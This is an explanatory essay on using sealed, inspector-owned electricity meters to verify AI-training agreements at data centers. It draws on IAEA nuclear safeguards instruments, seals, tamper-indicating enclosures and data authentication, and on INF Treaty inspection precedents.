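# Sealed inspector instruments in host-state facilities: what nuclear safeguards and the INF Treaty show about independent electricity meters at AI data centers

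## Why would inspectors want their own electricity meter at an AI data center?

Researchers have begun to work out how one country could check another's promises about training large AI models, such as a promise to announce any very large training run before it starts. One idea is to put an electricity meter in the data center where the training happens. Inspectors would own the meter, seal it and read it themselves. No government has publicly accepted such a meter. The closest precedents are the instruments that nuclear inspectors keep in other countries' plants and the equipment that American inspectors set up outside a Soviet missile factory in the late 1980s.

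### Why electricity

Training an AI model means making small, repeated adjustments to billions of numbers inside it as it processes a huge set of examples. Thousands of accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, share the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "large-scale" only for thousands of such chips running for several months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a training cluster as an industrial installation and considers its need for power, cooling and networking promising for monitoring.

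An AI data center's electricity demand rises with the number of accelerators and how hard they work. Each accelerator draws some power just by being on, more when it calculates, and more again when it moves data to and from memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the demand of ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip the field uses as a standard unit for measuring computing capacity, at about 10 megawatts (MW). The relationship is only rough, because the type of calculation, the clock speed and the cooling all change how much computing each watt supports. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta even saw throughput vary by one or two percent with the time of day while training Llama 3. Still, seventy thousand accelerators cannot all run without tens of megawatts.

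Inspectors can also measure electricity at the edge of the site, without opening a server or reading any code. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might capture the power draw of a whole data center, whereas precise readings for each chip could require redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors. It is less clear how much a whole-site reading reveals about the work inside, though *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports good results in simulation.

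Load alone does not show that a site is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw a high, flat load around the clock, and that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. This matters a good deal when searching a national grid for a secret data center, but much less at a site whose owner has already said what it is.

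### Whose figures?

Electricity systems already produce data that inspectors might use instead of installing their own meter. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a country could monitor a rival's energy use without its consent, using either grid data that spies obtain or devices that measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high.

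The economists' method depends on the energy figures being more reliable than the growth figures, which was plausible because officials had less reason to tamper with the energy figures. The precedent is weaker for an agreement based on energy figures, because the agreement would give officials a reason to tamper with them.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the utility's cooperation as a requirement for power monitoring. Where the state owns the utility, as it does across nearly all of China, this means the inspected party must cooperate. The utility's staff install, calibrate and read the billing meter. The utility also keeps the control-room records of power flowing through the substation, and a government statistics office adds up the results and publishes them. An inspector who checks the bill against the control-room log, and the log against the statistical yearbook, is therefore only comparing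 the state's own figures with each other. A match would not rule out falsification, because a dishonest utility would take care to keep its records consistent.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, divides the information used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, into what a state provides, what the agency collects itself, and other relevant information such as news reports or tips from other governments. In her account, the system works because the agency compares these three streams. Electricity bills, grid logs and national statistics all belong to the first stream, even if different offices issue them.

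Private ownership of the grid would remove some of this difficulty, but it doesn't by itself produce good data. On 27 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the Energy Information Administration, which compiles American energy statistics, put forward a plan to survey every data center of at least 1 MW once a year. It would then have figures for each facility, where it now has to estimate their power use. So even in the United States, official statistics do not yet include the facility-level figures an inspector would want. If the survey goes ahead, it will rely on what the filers report.

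### The proposed meter, and who would do what

The remedy under discussion is an independent electricity meter that the inspectors would own, seal and read, separate from the utility's billing meter. A seal is a device with a unique identity that shows whether anyone has opened the thing it closes. People can still get in, but they leave evidence and have to explain it at the inspectors' next visit.

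In arms control, the *host state* is the state where the site stands and whose compliance is in question. The *operator* is the company or agency that runs the site, and the *inspectorate* is whoever does the checking, whether an international agency or the other side of a treaty. At a civilian nuclear reactor, these are usually three separate bodies with somewhat different interests. The government signs the agreement, a power company that mostly wants to generate electricity runs the plant, and the IAEA inspects. At an AI data center in a state that owns its grid, the host state also sells the electricity and might own the operator too. A separate meter is worth the trouble there because one party would control the building, the cable that feeds it and the records of what the cable carried.

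Baker and colleagues come closest to describing this arrangement. They propose putting measuring devices in tamper-evident packaging and having inspectors read the logs on site under the facility owner's supervision, a practice they take from the IAEA. The owner could open a random sample of the devices to check that they do only what was agreed. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, since even a perfect meter measures only the cable it is on.

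All this remains a proposal. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed need years of research first, though they argue that physical access for inspectors can often replace missing technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful. They think states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort to build dedicated hardware and install it on site. The most recent survey, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), brings together Chinese and Western scholars and finds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

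Utilities have relied on electricity meters for more than a century, and engineers can test a meter's accuracy in a laboratory. No one has tested whether a government would let a foreign body install a meter on the power supply of one of its most valuable facilities, or whether inspectors could still trust the readings after leaving the meter with that government for six months. The only relevant evidence on these two questions is experience with real host states, which comes from nuclear plants and missile factories.

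### The IAEA and the INF Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects mainly under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement with the agency. Under the usual agreement, a state reports all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme, and the agency checks the report with on-site inspections, measurements, surveillance and tamper-indicating seals. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, 175 such agreements were in force in early 2020 and the agency had about 270 inspectors, which partly explains why it leaves instruments at the sites. The agency also publishes targets for detection. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much unirradiated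 plutonium within a month. Nobody has agreed on similar targets for computing. Inspectors monitoring electricity would need to know how many missing megawatts matter and how soon they must notice the loss. Daley expects these targets to be set by political agreement, with technical evidence limiting the choices but not determining them.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF Treaty, worked differently because the parties inspected each other directly instead of through an agency. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987 and agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, then sent inspectors to check each other's lists, so each country was both host state and inspectorate. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Mauricio Baker ranks this system among the strongest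 that any two states have put into practice and finds no known major failure in it, though undetected cheating would be missing from that record. On-site inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Because this dispute arose after inspections had ended, it shows little about how well the inspectors and their instruments had worked.

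### Declared and undeclared sites

A *declared facility* is one that the host state has reported under an agreement and opened to checks. Inspectors have to establish that what the state says about its declared facilities is true, which safeguards officials call correctness, and that the state has no others, which they call completeness. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, even though the country had safeguards in place. Six years later the agency's board approved a new protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider access. Hidden sites were still hard to find, and it was a dissident group that exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

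The AI proposals have the same division, and electricity monitoring appears on both sides of it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that five include monitoring power consumption to detect hidden capacity. An independent meter would instead be installed at a known site and could measure only the electricity used there.

The obvious objection is that inspectors may not find hidden facilities. If they cannot, Koopmanschap and Barten write, the regime covers only the computing that states choose to show. They think satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, mostly by their cooling equipment, when no one is deliberately concealing them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. If a state is trying to hide a site, they cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end of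 that range to be difficult to conceal.

Inspectors would still have reason to meter declared sites because those are the easiest places to cheat. The chips, power lines, cooling and staff are already there, and all have an innocent explanation. A state that could run twice the computing it reports behind its own billing meter would not need a secret facility. A trustworthy meter would push such a state towards building one, which would need its own chips and power supply and which satellites, informants and chip-tracking schemes might detect. The meter's usefulness therefore depends on how good those other methods are. If they are poor, the meter would mostly move the violation to another site.

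### A site of 100 megawatts

Suppose a host state has declared a data center that draws a steady 100 MW. It may use about as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to UA.News' *US Senate questions benefits of AI data centers*, but it is mid-sized by current standards. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that the finance chief of Exelon, an American utility group, said typical connection requests used to be around 50 MW and now often run to 1,000 MW or more.

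Suppose also that the site needs 1.4 kilowatts for each accelerator. The H100 itself can draw 700 watts, and the rest goes to the other parts of the server, the network, the losses in power conversion and the cooling. The number of accelerators that the site can run at full load is then

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000.

Both inputs are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to the second. With Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of 1 kW per chip, 100 MW would supply 100,000 accelerators. Newer chips draw more than the H100, so 100 MW would supply fewer than 71,000 of them. Even with a flawless meter, an inspector would have to know what hardware the site runs before converting megawatts into a number of chips.

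Under the same assumption, each megawatt that bypasses the meter could run about 700 more accelerators. A concealed 10 MW supply could run about 7,100, a tenth as many as at the declared site.

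## How does the IAEA measure inside a plant when no inspector is there?

### The right to leave an instrument behind

States without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements that follow one model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 74, inspectors may measure all the nuclear material covered by the agreement and check that the operator's instruments work. Paragraph 75 lets the agency arrange "to use its own equipment for independent measurement and surveillance", so inspectors can bring a detector, take a reading and carry the detector home. They can install a detector and leave it running, or apply seals, only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements".

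The agency and the state also negotiate the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed document with an attachment for each facility. It lists the "strategic points", the only places in a plant that inspectors may enter on a routine visit, and the two sides can revise it without amending the safeguards agreement. A state that signs the agreement accepts in principle that the agency may keep instruments on its territory, but it still has a say in which instruments are installed and where.

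Both sides are supposed to make every effort to finish the arrangements within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force. The state has a reason to hurry, because until the two sides settle the strategic points, inspectors checking the state's first report may go anywhere the report shows nuclear material. An agreement on data centers could copy this default by giving inspectors broad access until the meter is running and narrower access afterwards. If a state refuses to cooperate, the agency's governing board can demand action that it considers essential and urgent. The board can also report the state to the UN Security Council when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing.

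The IAEA's model agreement also limits inspectors' time on site. Its ceiling on routine inspections allows one sixth of a person-year for each reactor, and inspections of larger facilities may be no more intensive than the agency needs to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the material's location and quantity. The IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, which would come to about eleven days each if spread evenly over the roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations it checked in 2024. The agency needs another source of information for the rest of the year, and paragraph 6 of the model text requires it to use instruments at strategic points as far as technology permits.

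When the IAEA decides how often to inspect a plant, it must consider how far the plant's operator is functionally independent of the state's accounting system. A host that owned the data center, the utility and the meter readings would do badly on this criterion, which would be an argument for more instruments or more visits.

### From a fuel bundle to a conclusion

Most power reactors shut down to refuel, and inspectors can visit then. CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, refuel while running and discharge short bundles of spent fuel throughout the year. Each bundle contains some plutonium, so the agency wants to know about every one that leaves the core.

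The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), the agency's handbook of instruments, describes detectors that track spent fuel from the reactor core to the storage pond. One monitor, in an area that people cannot enter, continuously records neutrons and gamma rays at the face of the core, where a discharged bundle produces a recognisable signal. A second detector, on the route to the pond, counts the bundles and records their direction, even when two travel together, as they normally do. Another monitor covers the access ports that are not on the normal route and shows only whether any spent fuel came out through them. Without it, an operator could remove fuel through a side exit without affecting the main count. Similarly, hidden cables at a data center would let power bypass the electricity meter.

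The detector signals go to a cabinet inside the plant. The cabinet contains a module that collects the signals, an industrial computer that stores them and a backup power supply for short outages. It is tamper-indicating, so anyone who opens it should leave evidence. Encryption protects data that leave the site.

The agency tests each system at its headquarters with simulated signals for at least 90 days, the typical time a system must run between inspectors' visits. It sends a system to a plant only if it runs for that period without failing. The agency repeatedly looked for suitable commercial cameras, but even the closest matches needed expensive modifications. Good electricity meters are easier to buy, but manufacturers design them for utilities that trust their own staff, so an inspectorate might also need expensive modifications.

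If surveillance of a cask of spent fuel is interrupted, inspectors can lower a detector into the cask and compare its radiation profile with an earlier one. If the profiles match, the fuel is still there. But inspectors can't measure a data center's past electricity use again, because the energy has already dissipated as heat. An electricity meter would therefore need plenty of data storage and backup power to avoid gaps in its record.

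How often an instrument records also matters. The agency sets the interval between camera pictures well below the shortest time in which anyone could remove an item, so that at least two images show it moving. An electricity meter that kept only a monthly total would include the energy from a week of undeclared activity but would not show when it happened. Inspectors would have to decide on the shortest violation worth catching and set the recording interval to match.

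Inspectors either collect the data on a visit, or the system sends them encrypted to the agency's headquarters in Vienna or a regional office. Tariq Rauf (2020), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, points out that remote transmission saves inspectors from fetching data and gives early warning when an instrument starts to fail. Without it, a sensor that breaks the day after a visit could go unnoticed until the next one. States that have accepted the additional protocol, the 1997 extension of inspectors' powers, must permit remote transmission. The agency has to negotiate it with other states.

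At a CANDU reactor, the inspector then compares a summary of the recorded discharges with the operator's declaration and looks for fuel movements that do not match. If the operator declared twelve bundles and the counter registered fourteen, the inspector can ask about the two extra bundles. Camera footage takes longer to review, and the IAEA uses machine learning to automate routine parts of the work, freeing analysts for more valuable tasks.

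A matching record supports the fairly narrow finding that this plant handled its declared fuel as declared. The agency combines such findings with inspections, the state's reports and other information to reach a yearly conclusion about the whole state. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that in 75 states all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For another 61 states with the additional protocol, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had undeclared material or activities.

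In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission. Remote transmission had grown from 137 facilities in 2018 to 159 in 2022, according to the agency. The IAEA also uses unattended measuring systems, which have radiation detectors and other sensors. Rauf counts 171 of these in 24 states, based on the agency's data for 2018.

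Replacing equipment on this scale takes years. The agency planned to start introducing its new generation of cameras in 2012 and did not expect to finish before 2020. By 2018, 881 of its 1,563 cameras were of the new type. An AI data center may change its chips several times over such a period, which is one reason to prefer a meter on the power supply over an instrument built around a particular server.

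### The enrichment monitor at Natanz

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share, and weapons designers generally want about 90 percent. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and the European Union. Inspectors at the Natanz enrichment plant could check this by taking samples, but results took three weeks or longer, mostly because the samples had to travel to laboratories in Austria. Just before the deal took effect in January 2016, the IAEA installed the Online Enrichment Monitor, which could measure enrichment continuously.

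Uranium flows through the plant's pipes as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The monitor's gamma-ray detector sits on a pipe leading out of the centrifuges that enrich the uranium. It contains a sodium iodide crystal that gives off a flash of light when a gamma ray hits it. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy, so counting the flashes from gamma rays of that energy shows how much uranium-235 is in that stretch of pipe.

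The count alone does not give the enrichment, because it could rise either when the gas is richer in uranium-235 or when there is simply more gas. The monitor therefore also measures pressure and temperature, from which it works out the total amount of uranium. At low pressure the number of gas molecules in a fixed length of pipe is proportional to pressure divided by absolute temperature, so in simplified form

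enrichment = k × R × T ÷ P.

R is the rate of gamma rays from the gas, T is the gas's absolute temperature, P is its pressure, and k is a calibration constant that depends on the pipe and the detector. If the detector counts 1,000 gamma rays a second from gas enriched to 3.67 percent, a rise to 1,090 at the same pressure and temperature means the enrichment has gone up to 4.0 percent. At 20 percent the count would be about 5,450.

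Sealing the gamma detector alone would not be enough, because the formula also uses the pressure reading. If someone made the pressure sensor read 10 percent too high, the calculated enrichment would be about 9 percent too low, even with the gamma detector working perfectly. In the IAEA's design, every component sits in a sealed box, special tubing connects the boxes, and a special paint helps to reveal tampering. The computer that does the calculation, stores the results and sends them on in encrypted form has its own sealed cabinet. An electricity meter has a similar weakness, since it multiplies voltage by current and measures each with a separate sensor.

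An older instrument, the continuous enrichment monitor, showed only whether a plant was producing low-enriched uranium, and it used a radioactive source to gauge the gas pressure. The Natanz device measures the enrichment level and needs no radioactive source, which makes it safer to maintain. Laboratory analysis is still more precise, so the agency kept taking some samples and used the device to cover the time between them.

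The monitors at Natanz apparently sent their readings only within the site, not straight to Vienna. Rauf quotes an agency report on monitors and electronic seals that communicate with inspectors within nuclear sites, and a comment below his article says that the enrichment monitors communicate only on site. This became a problem in early 2020, when the pandemic threatened travel to Iran. According to another comment there, the agency serviced its cameras in Iran in February and March and expanded their storage so they could run for up to four months without a visit. Iran later had the monitoring equipment that the agency used under the nuclear deal removed, and the agency stopped all verification in the country when Israel attacked in June 2025 (IAEA 2025).

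For a few years, though, the monitor measured enrichment, the quantity that the deal limited, so a reading well above 3.67 percent would itself have been evidence of a violation. A meter on a power cable cannot provide such direct evidence for a rule about AI training, because the rule would concern computing and the meter measures electricity.

### Heavy water at Khondab

Under the same deal, the agency used a second kind of meter at Iran's heavy water plant at Khondab. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium suited to weapons. Iran agreed to limit its stock of heavy water, at first to 130 tonnes, and to let the agency monitor how much the plant made. An unattended flow-rate monitor measured the plant's output. Adding up the flow over time gives the tonnage produced, much as an electricity meter adds up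 power to give kilowatt-hours.

Inspectors can check a plant's production total against its stock. If the plant makes two tonnes in a month and its stock grows by only one, the operator has to account for the other tonne, which it might have sold, used or hidden. Electricity use would need a different check at a data center, which stores very little of the electricity it buys.

The legal basis was also different. Heavy water is not nuclear material, so the ordinary safeguards agreement did not cover its production at Khondab the way it covered uranium at Natanz. Monitoring it depended on a political deal written for one country. Similarly, an electricity meter at a data center would be allowed only as long as the agreement that authorized it remained in force.

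### Reactor power as a stand-in for plutonium

The IAEA instrument most like the proposed electricity meter is the power monitor it uses at research reactors, which scientists run for experiments, testing and making medical isotopes. These reactors can also make plutonium, because some of the uranium in or around the core absorbs neutrons and turns into it. Higher power makes more neutrons available for this, so an operator might want to run the reactor above its declared power.

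The agency could try to follow a reactor's power by measuring the radiation around it. The difficulty, according to the IAEA's handbook, is that operators of research reactors can rearrange the core, which changes the radiation level. The agency therefore uses an instrument that does not depend on radiation at all, the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor. It measures the flow and temperature of the water in the reactor's primary cooling loop, the circuit that carries heat away from the core. The power then follows from a heat balance:

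power = mass flow × specific heat × temperature difference.

The specific heat of water, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, is about 4.18 kilojoules. Suppose 240 kg of water passes through the core every second, entering at 35°C and leaving at 45°C. The reactor's thermal power is then

240 × 4.18 × 10 ≈ 10,000 kilowatts, or 10 MW.

Multiplying the power by the running time gives the energy, which can be used to estimate how much plutonium the reactor could have made. As a rule of thumb, a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes up to about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. Running at 10 MW for 300 days a year, it could make about 3 kg, well short of the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Making 8 kg in the same time would require about 27 MW. At the same flow, the water would leave about 27 degrees warmer than it entered. If the operator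 pumped more water to keep the temperature down, the flow sensor would register the increase.

Even a perfect power reading is only indirect evidence of plutonium production. Many research reactors use enriched fuel, which contains less of the uranium that turns into plutonium, so they make much less than one gram per megawatt-day. An operator could also place natural uranium near the core and make plutonium from it without exceeding the declared power. The handbook says that the monitor can help determine whether substantial amounts of fissile material "might have been generated", or confirm that the reactor ran as declared. Inspectors need to know about the fuel and anything else in the reactor to conclude more than that.

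Power readings at a data center have the same limitation. If the chips are known, the readings can be used to calculate the most computing the site could have done, but that maximum is the same whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The case for the meter would be strongest if the agreement limited a site's total power or computing, and weaker if it banned one use of the chips and allowed others.

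In one respect, a reactor's heat output is easier to monitor than a data center's electricity use. Nearly all of the heat has to leave through the reactor's cooling system, or the fuel would overheat, so a sensor in the right place measures almost all of it. A data center can draw power from several cables and its own generators, and servers work just as well on an unmetered supply.

A reactor's operator could still build another cooling circuit, so the agency also needs to know the plant's layout. The model agreement requires states to supply design information and to report relevant modifications early enough for the agency to adjust its checks. Inspectors can then verify the design on site. In some areas they use a laser scanner that records pipe positions to within millimetres and compares them with a scan made during construction. The agency uses the scanner mainly in the shielded rooms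 where operators handle highly radioactive material. A similar scan of a data center's switchrooms and cable routes could reveal a new connection. It would work best if inspectors made the first scan during construction, while the cables were visible.

Inspectors could also use a data center's heat balance to check its electricity meter, because almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, whichever cable it came through. If water carried away all the heat from the 100 MW site described earlier and warmed by 10°C, the flow would be about 2,400 kg a second. A hidden 10 MW supply would add a tenth to the heat, so either the flow or the temperature difference would have to rise.

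The heat check would be more complicated in practice, because many data centers use air for some of their cooling, evaporate water in towers or run several separate circuits. Inspectors would need sensors on every route by which a significant amount of heat could leave. This would take them further into the building than a meter at the grid connection, so the host would have more to object to. But it would also make a hidden power cable much harder to use, because the host would have to conceal the heat as well.

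## How can inspectors tell that a reading is real?

IAEA instruments work for months at a time in buildings that the host state controls. When inspectors look at the data, they have to consider that someone may have opened the instrument, replaced it with a copy, or changed the readings during transmission to Vienna. They can't rule out tampering from the readings alone, because anyone who fakes a reading will choose a plausible one.

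### The assumed adversary

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the opponent that IAEA equipment has to withstand, which it calls the "National Level Threat". Tolk worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also designs safeguards equipment, and Zendel worked at the IAEA. The opponent is a state with expert cryptographers, national computing resources and plenty of time. Its experts know everything about the system except the passwords and the secret keys, the long numbers that the instrument uses to encrypt and sign data. They can probably get a copy of the instrument to practise on, and they may know of undisclosed flaws in its operating system. If they damage a housing while breaking in, they can make an exact counterfeit. They can also reach everything outside the sealed housing, including the signal cables.

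The state might also alter what the instrument measures without tampering with the instrument itself, for instance by placing a radiation source or shielding near the detector. Tolk and Zendel expect the state to pick up the instrument's electromagnetic emissions to learn when it is measuring. An electricity meter would be less vulnerable to this because it would measure all the time.

If the host state already has the drawings, keeping the design secret protects nothing, and only the keys must stay secret. The inspectorate can therefore show the host how the meter works, which the host will want to know before it allows a foreign device on its power supply.

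States that share equipment with the agency often find these precautions frustrating and ask why it doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust these states want would often let them alter the equipment or the data, and the agency could then no longer claim that its conclusions were independent. People also ask whether anyone has ever tampered with the agency's instruments. Without adequate protection, Tolk and Zendel write, the only valid answer is "I don't know". That isn't evidence that tampering is common, but the argument holds even if it is rare, because a reading that the host could have faked does little to clear an honest host.

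Inspectors could accept weaker evidence that a reading is real. Baldwin (2014), in *Spent Fuel NDA Project*, examines how far an inspectorate could trust new detectors for used reactor fuel, and accepts that different users may set different standards. A user who sets a lower standard takes on some risk and should know what it is. Rival powers checking each other's AI data centers would probably want at least the IAEA's standard.

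### Seals

Inspectors close an instrument's housing with a seal. According to the IAEA's handbook, they have to examine the seal, the housing, and the wire that holds it shut, because an intact seal doesn't show that the housing stayed closed if the wire has been cut.

The traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap no larger than a coin. The inspector loops a wire around the item, tucks the ends into the base of the seal and snaps on the cap. The inside surfaces carry random scratches and smears of solder. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the enclosure, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with an image from when the seal was attached. A counterfeit would have different scratches. The IAEA's *Small Device Big Effect* reports that the agency verified more than 17,000 passive seals, which need no power supply,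 in 2021.

Comparing the scratches takes a lot of work, and the inspector has already left the plant by the time someone in Vienna notices that they don't match.

Inspectors can check a fibre-optic seal without removing it. Its loop is a bundle of plastic fibres instead of a wire, and closing the seal pushes a blade into the bundle, which cuts some strands at random. When the inspector shines a light into the ends, the fibres form a pattern of bright and dark spots, which a camera records for comparison with the original image.

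An electronic seal also shows when someone opened it. The model described in the IAEA's handbook sends a pulse of light around its fibre loop about eight times a second and records the date, time and duration of every opening. The fibre is 9 micrometres across, roughly a tenth as wide as a hair, and according to the handbook, there is no known way to splice it between two pulses.

If inspectors found a broken metal seal on an electricity meter after a three-month absence, they would have to doubt all three months of readings. An electronic seal records when it was opened, so they could still use the readings from before then.

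The IAEA is replacing its metal cap seals. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the new seal has an aluminium and polycarbonate body with a unique pattern etched into the surface, and inspectors check it on the spot with a handheld reader. The agency planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually retire all the metal seals.

Security is another reason for a new seal design, besides better reading. White, Parada and colleagues (2024) point out in *Puck Passive Loop Seal* that a seal left in the field for longer gives an adversary more time to plan an attack, and that once someone finds a weakness, they can exploit it for as long as the design stays in use. The metal cap seal has been in service for more than 45 years.

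Their own prototype shows how hard it is to make a seal that reacts only to tampering. It is a clear plastic disc, 30 mm across, filled with coloured beads that turn black on contact with air. Drilling into the disc or pulling out its wire lets air in. Of 83 discs the team assembled for testing, one turned black untouched, and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. The discs also darkened by themselves over three or four months, enough that an inspector could mistake them for opened ones. The team traced this ageing to the soft plugs through which the wire passes, but had not fixed it. An honest host with a seal like this on its meter could be falsely accused several times a year.

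Inspectors can't always be there to fit or remove a seal. Sandia's *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* reports that the IAEA lets operators apply seals or remove them, but not both. An operator who could do both might open the container and reseal it with nobody else present. At a data center, the same rule would let an electrician break the seal in an emergency, as long as an inspector came to fit the new one.

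### Enclosures and cables

A seal on the cabinet door is no use if someone can cut through the back unnoticed, so damage anywhere on the surface, including the welds, has to be detectable. Baldwin gives the example of a powder-coated case, on which a repaired hole leaves a visible irregular patch. For containers of nuclear material, the IAEA also has a laser scanner that maps cracks, pits and dents in the surface. Inspectors can compare the map with an earlier one to detect cutting and rewelding. Tolk and Zendel advise designers to keep the surface small, because inspectors have to look at all of it.

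Enclosures have had less attention than seals. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), enclosures were "still lacking sufficient attention", and the IAEA had one approved design for instrument cabinets.

Some instruments also detect tampering. The electronic seal has switches that sense when its case is opened, and it is lined with a foil of fine wire that a drill would break. Either event makes the seal erase its secret keys, and an emergency battery with a life of about ten years ensures that it always has enough power to do so. An intruder who got inside would then have the electronics but not the keys needed to sign false data. A related Sandia device switches to a default key after erasing its own, so the inspectorate can tell that something has happened.

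The cables are harder to protect because many sensors send out an analog signal, and cryptography works only on digital data. In Baldwin's example, a cable connects a detector under water in a fuel pool to electronics outside. If only the electronics are in a tamper-indicating enclosure, someone could disconnect the detector and feed in an artificial signal, which the electronics would process and sign as usual.

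Designers can convert the signal to digital form and sign it at the sensor, or they can run the cable inside a housing that would show any break-in. Sandia's overview describes metal conduit that the inspector examines by eye, and says a better method is needed. An electricity meter has the same problem because it measures a large supply through instrument transformers, which scale the current and voltage down to levels the meter can handle and send it an ordinary electrical signal. The transformers, the meter and the wiring between them would all have to be inside enclosures that inspectors can check.

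### Vulnerability assessment

Before the IAEA uses a sealing system or an unattended monitor, it has an independent body look for weaknesses. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, a Sandia study from 2017, adds that this body works under a different national support programme from the one developing the equipment. Because the developers know what they meant the device to do, outsiders are more likely to test it in ways the developers did not intend.

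An assessment covers only the version of an instrument the assessors saw, so *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (Haddal, DeLand and colleagues) recommends a new assessment after every modification. This would make software updates to an electricity meter slow and expensive, which would favor a simple meter that rarely needs them.

Even if competent assessors fail to defeat an instrument, it may not be secure, because their time and methods are limited and the host's experts may have years. Tolk and Zendel's description of the adversary is useful here because it specifies how much knowledge and equipment assessors should assume the host has.

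### Signatures, time stamps and hash chains

Seals and enclosures protect the instrument, but its readings travel through the host's building and often over the public internet, so inspectors need a way to detect changes made in transit. Tolk and Zendel define data authentication as a cryptographic process that gives assurance that the data came from the designated sensor, were collected in the right time window, and have not been modified since.

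The process relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often compared to a fingerprint. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find other data with the same fingerprint. But anyone can calculate a fingerprint, so a forger who changes a reading could send the new fingerprint with it.

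A digital signature prevents this by adding a secret. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, explains how it works in a Sandia device that monitors sealed containers. The device generates two linked keys inside its housing, keeps the private key and gives out the public one. To sign a message, it calculates the message's fingerprint and encrypts it with the private key. The inspectorate decrypts this fingerprint with the public key and compares it with the fingerprint it calculates from the message it received. If the two match, the message came from a device holding the private key, and nobody has changed it. Coram and colleagues estimate that even the most powerful computers would need decades to work out the private key from the public one, given keys of reasonable length.

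The first version of the Sandia device shared one secret key with the inspectorate, which takes less computing and so saves the battery. But anyone who stole that key could forge messages, and the key existed outside the device from the day someone loaded it. An electricity meter has mains power, so it could run the more demanding calculation that avoids a shared key.

Signatures are also better than shared keys when two governments might dispute the data. With a shared key, the inspectorate could have forged an incriminating reading, and an accused host would point this out. With a signature, only the meter has the private key, and the host can use the public key to check that the reading is authentic. Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* compares the two methods for inspections under the nuclear test-ban treaty and lists non-repudiation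 among the requirements, meaning that whoever signed a message can't later deny it.

The inspectorate still has to be sure that the public key it holds is the meter's. If the key first arrives over the host's network, the host could substitute its own, and its forged messages would then pass the check. Coram and colleagues' solution is to have a separate machine, controlled by the inspectorate, sign the device's public key somewhere safe, such as the inspectorate's headquarters. The inspectorate can later recognise the key by that signature, whatever network it came over.

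The IAEA has made public-key methods standard for new instruments that send data remotely. *Evolution of RAINSTORM* (Brunhuber and Morgan, 2014) describes both the requirements, which the agency published in 2013, and a hardware token that protects the private key. The Online Enrichment Monitor, which the agency later installed at Natanz, was one of the first instruments to comply.

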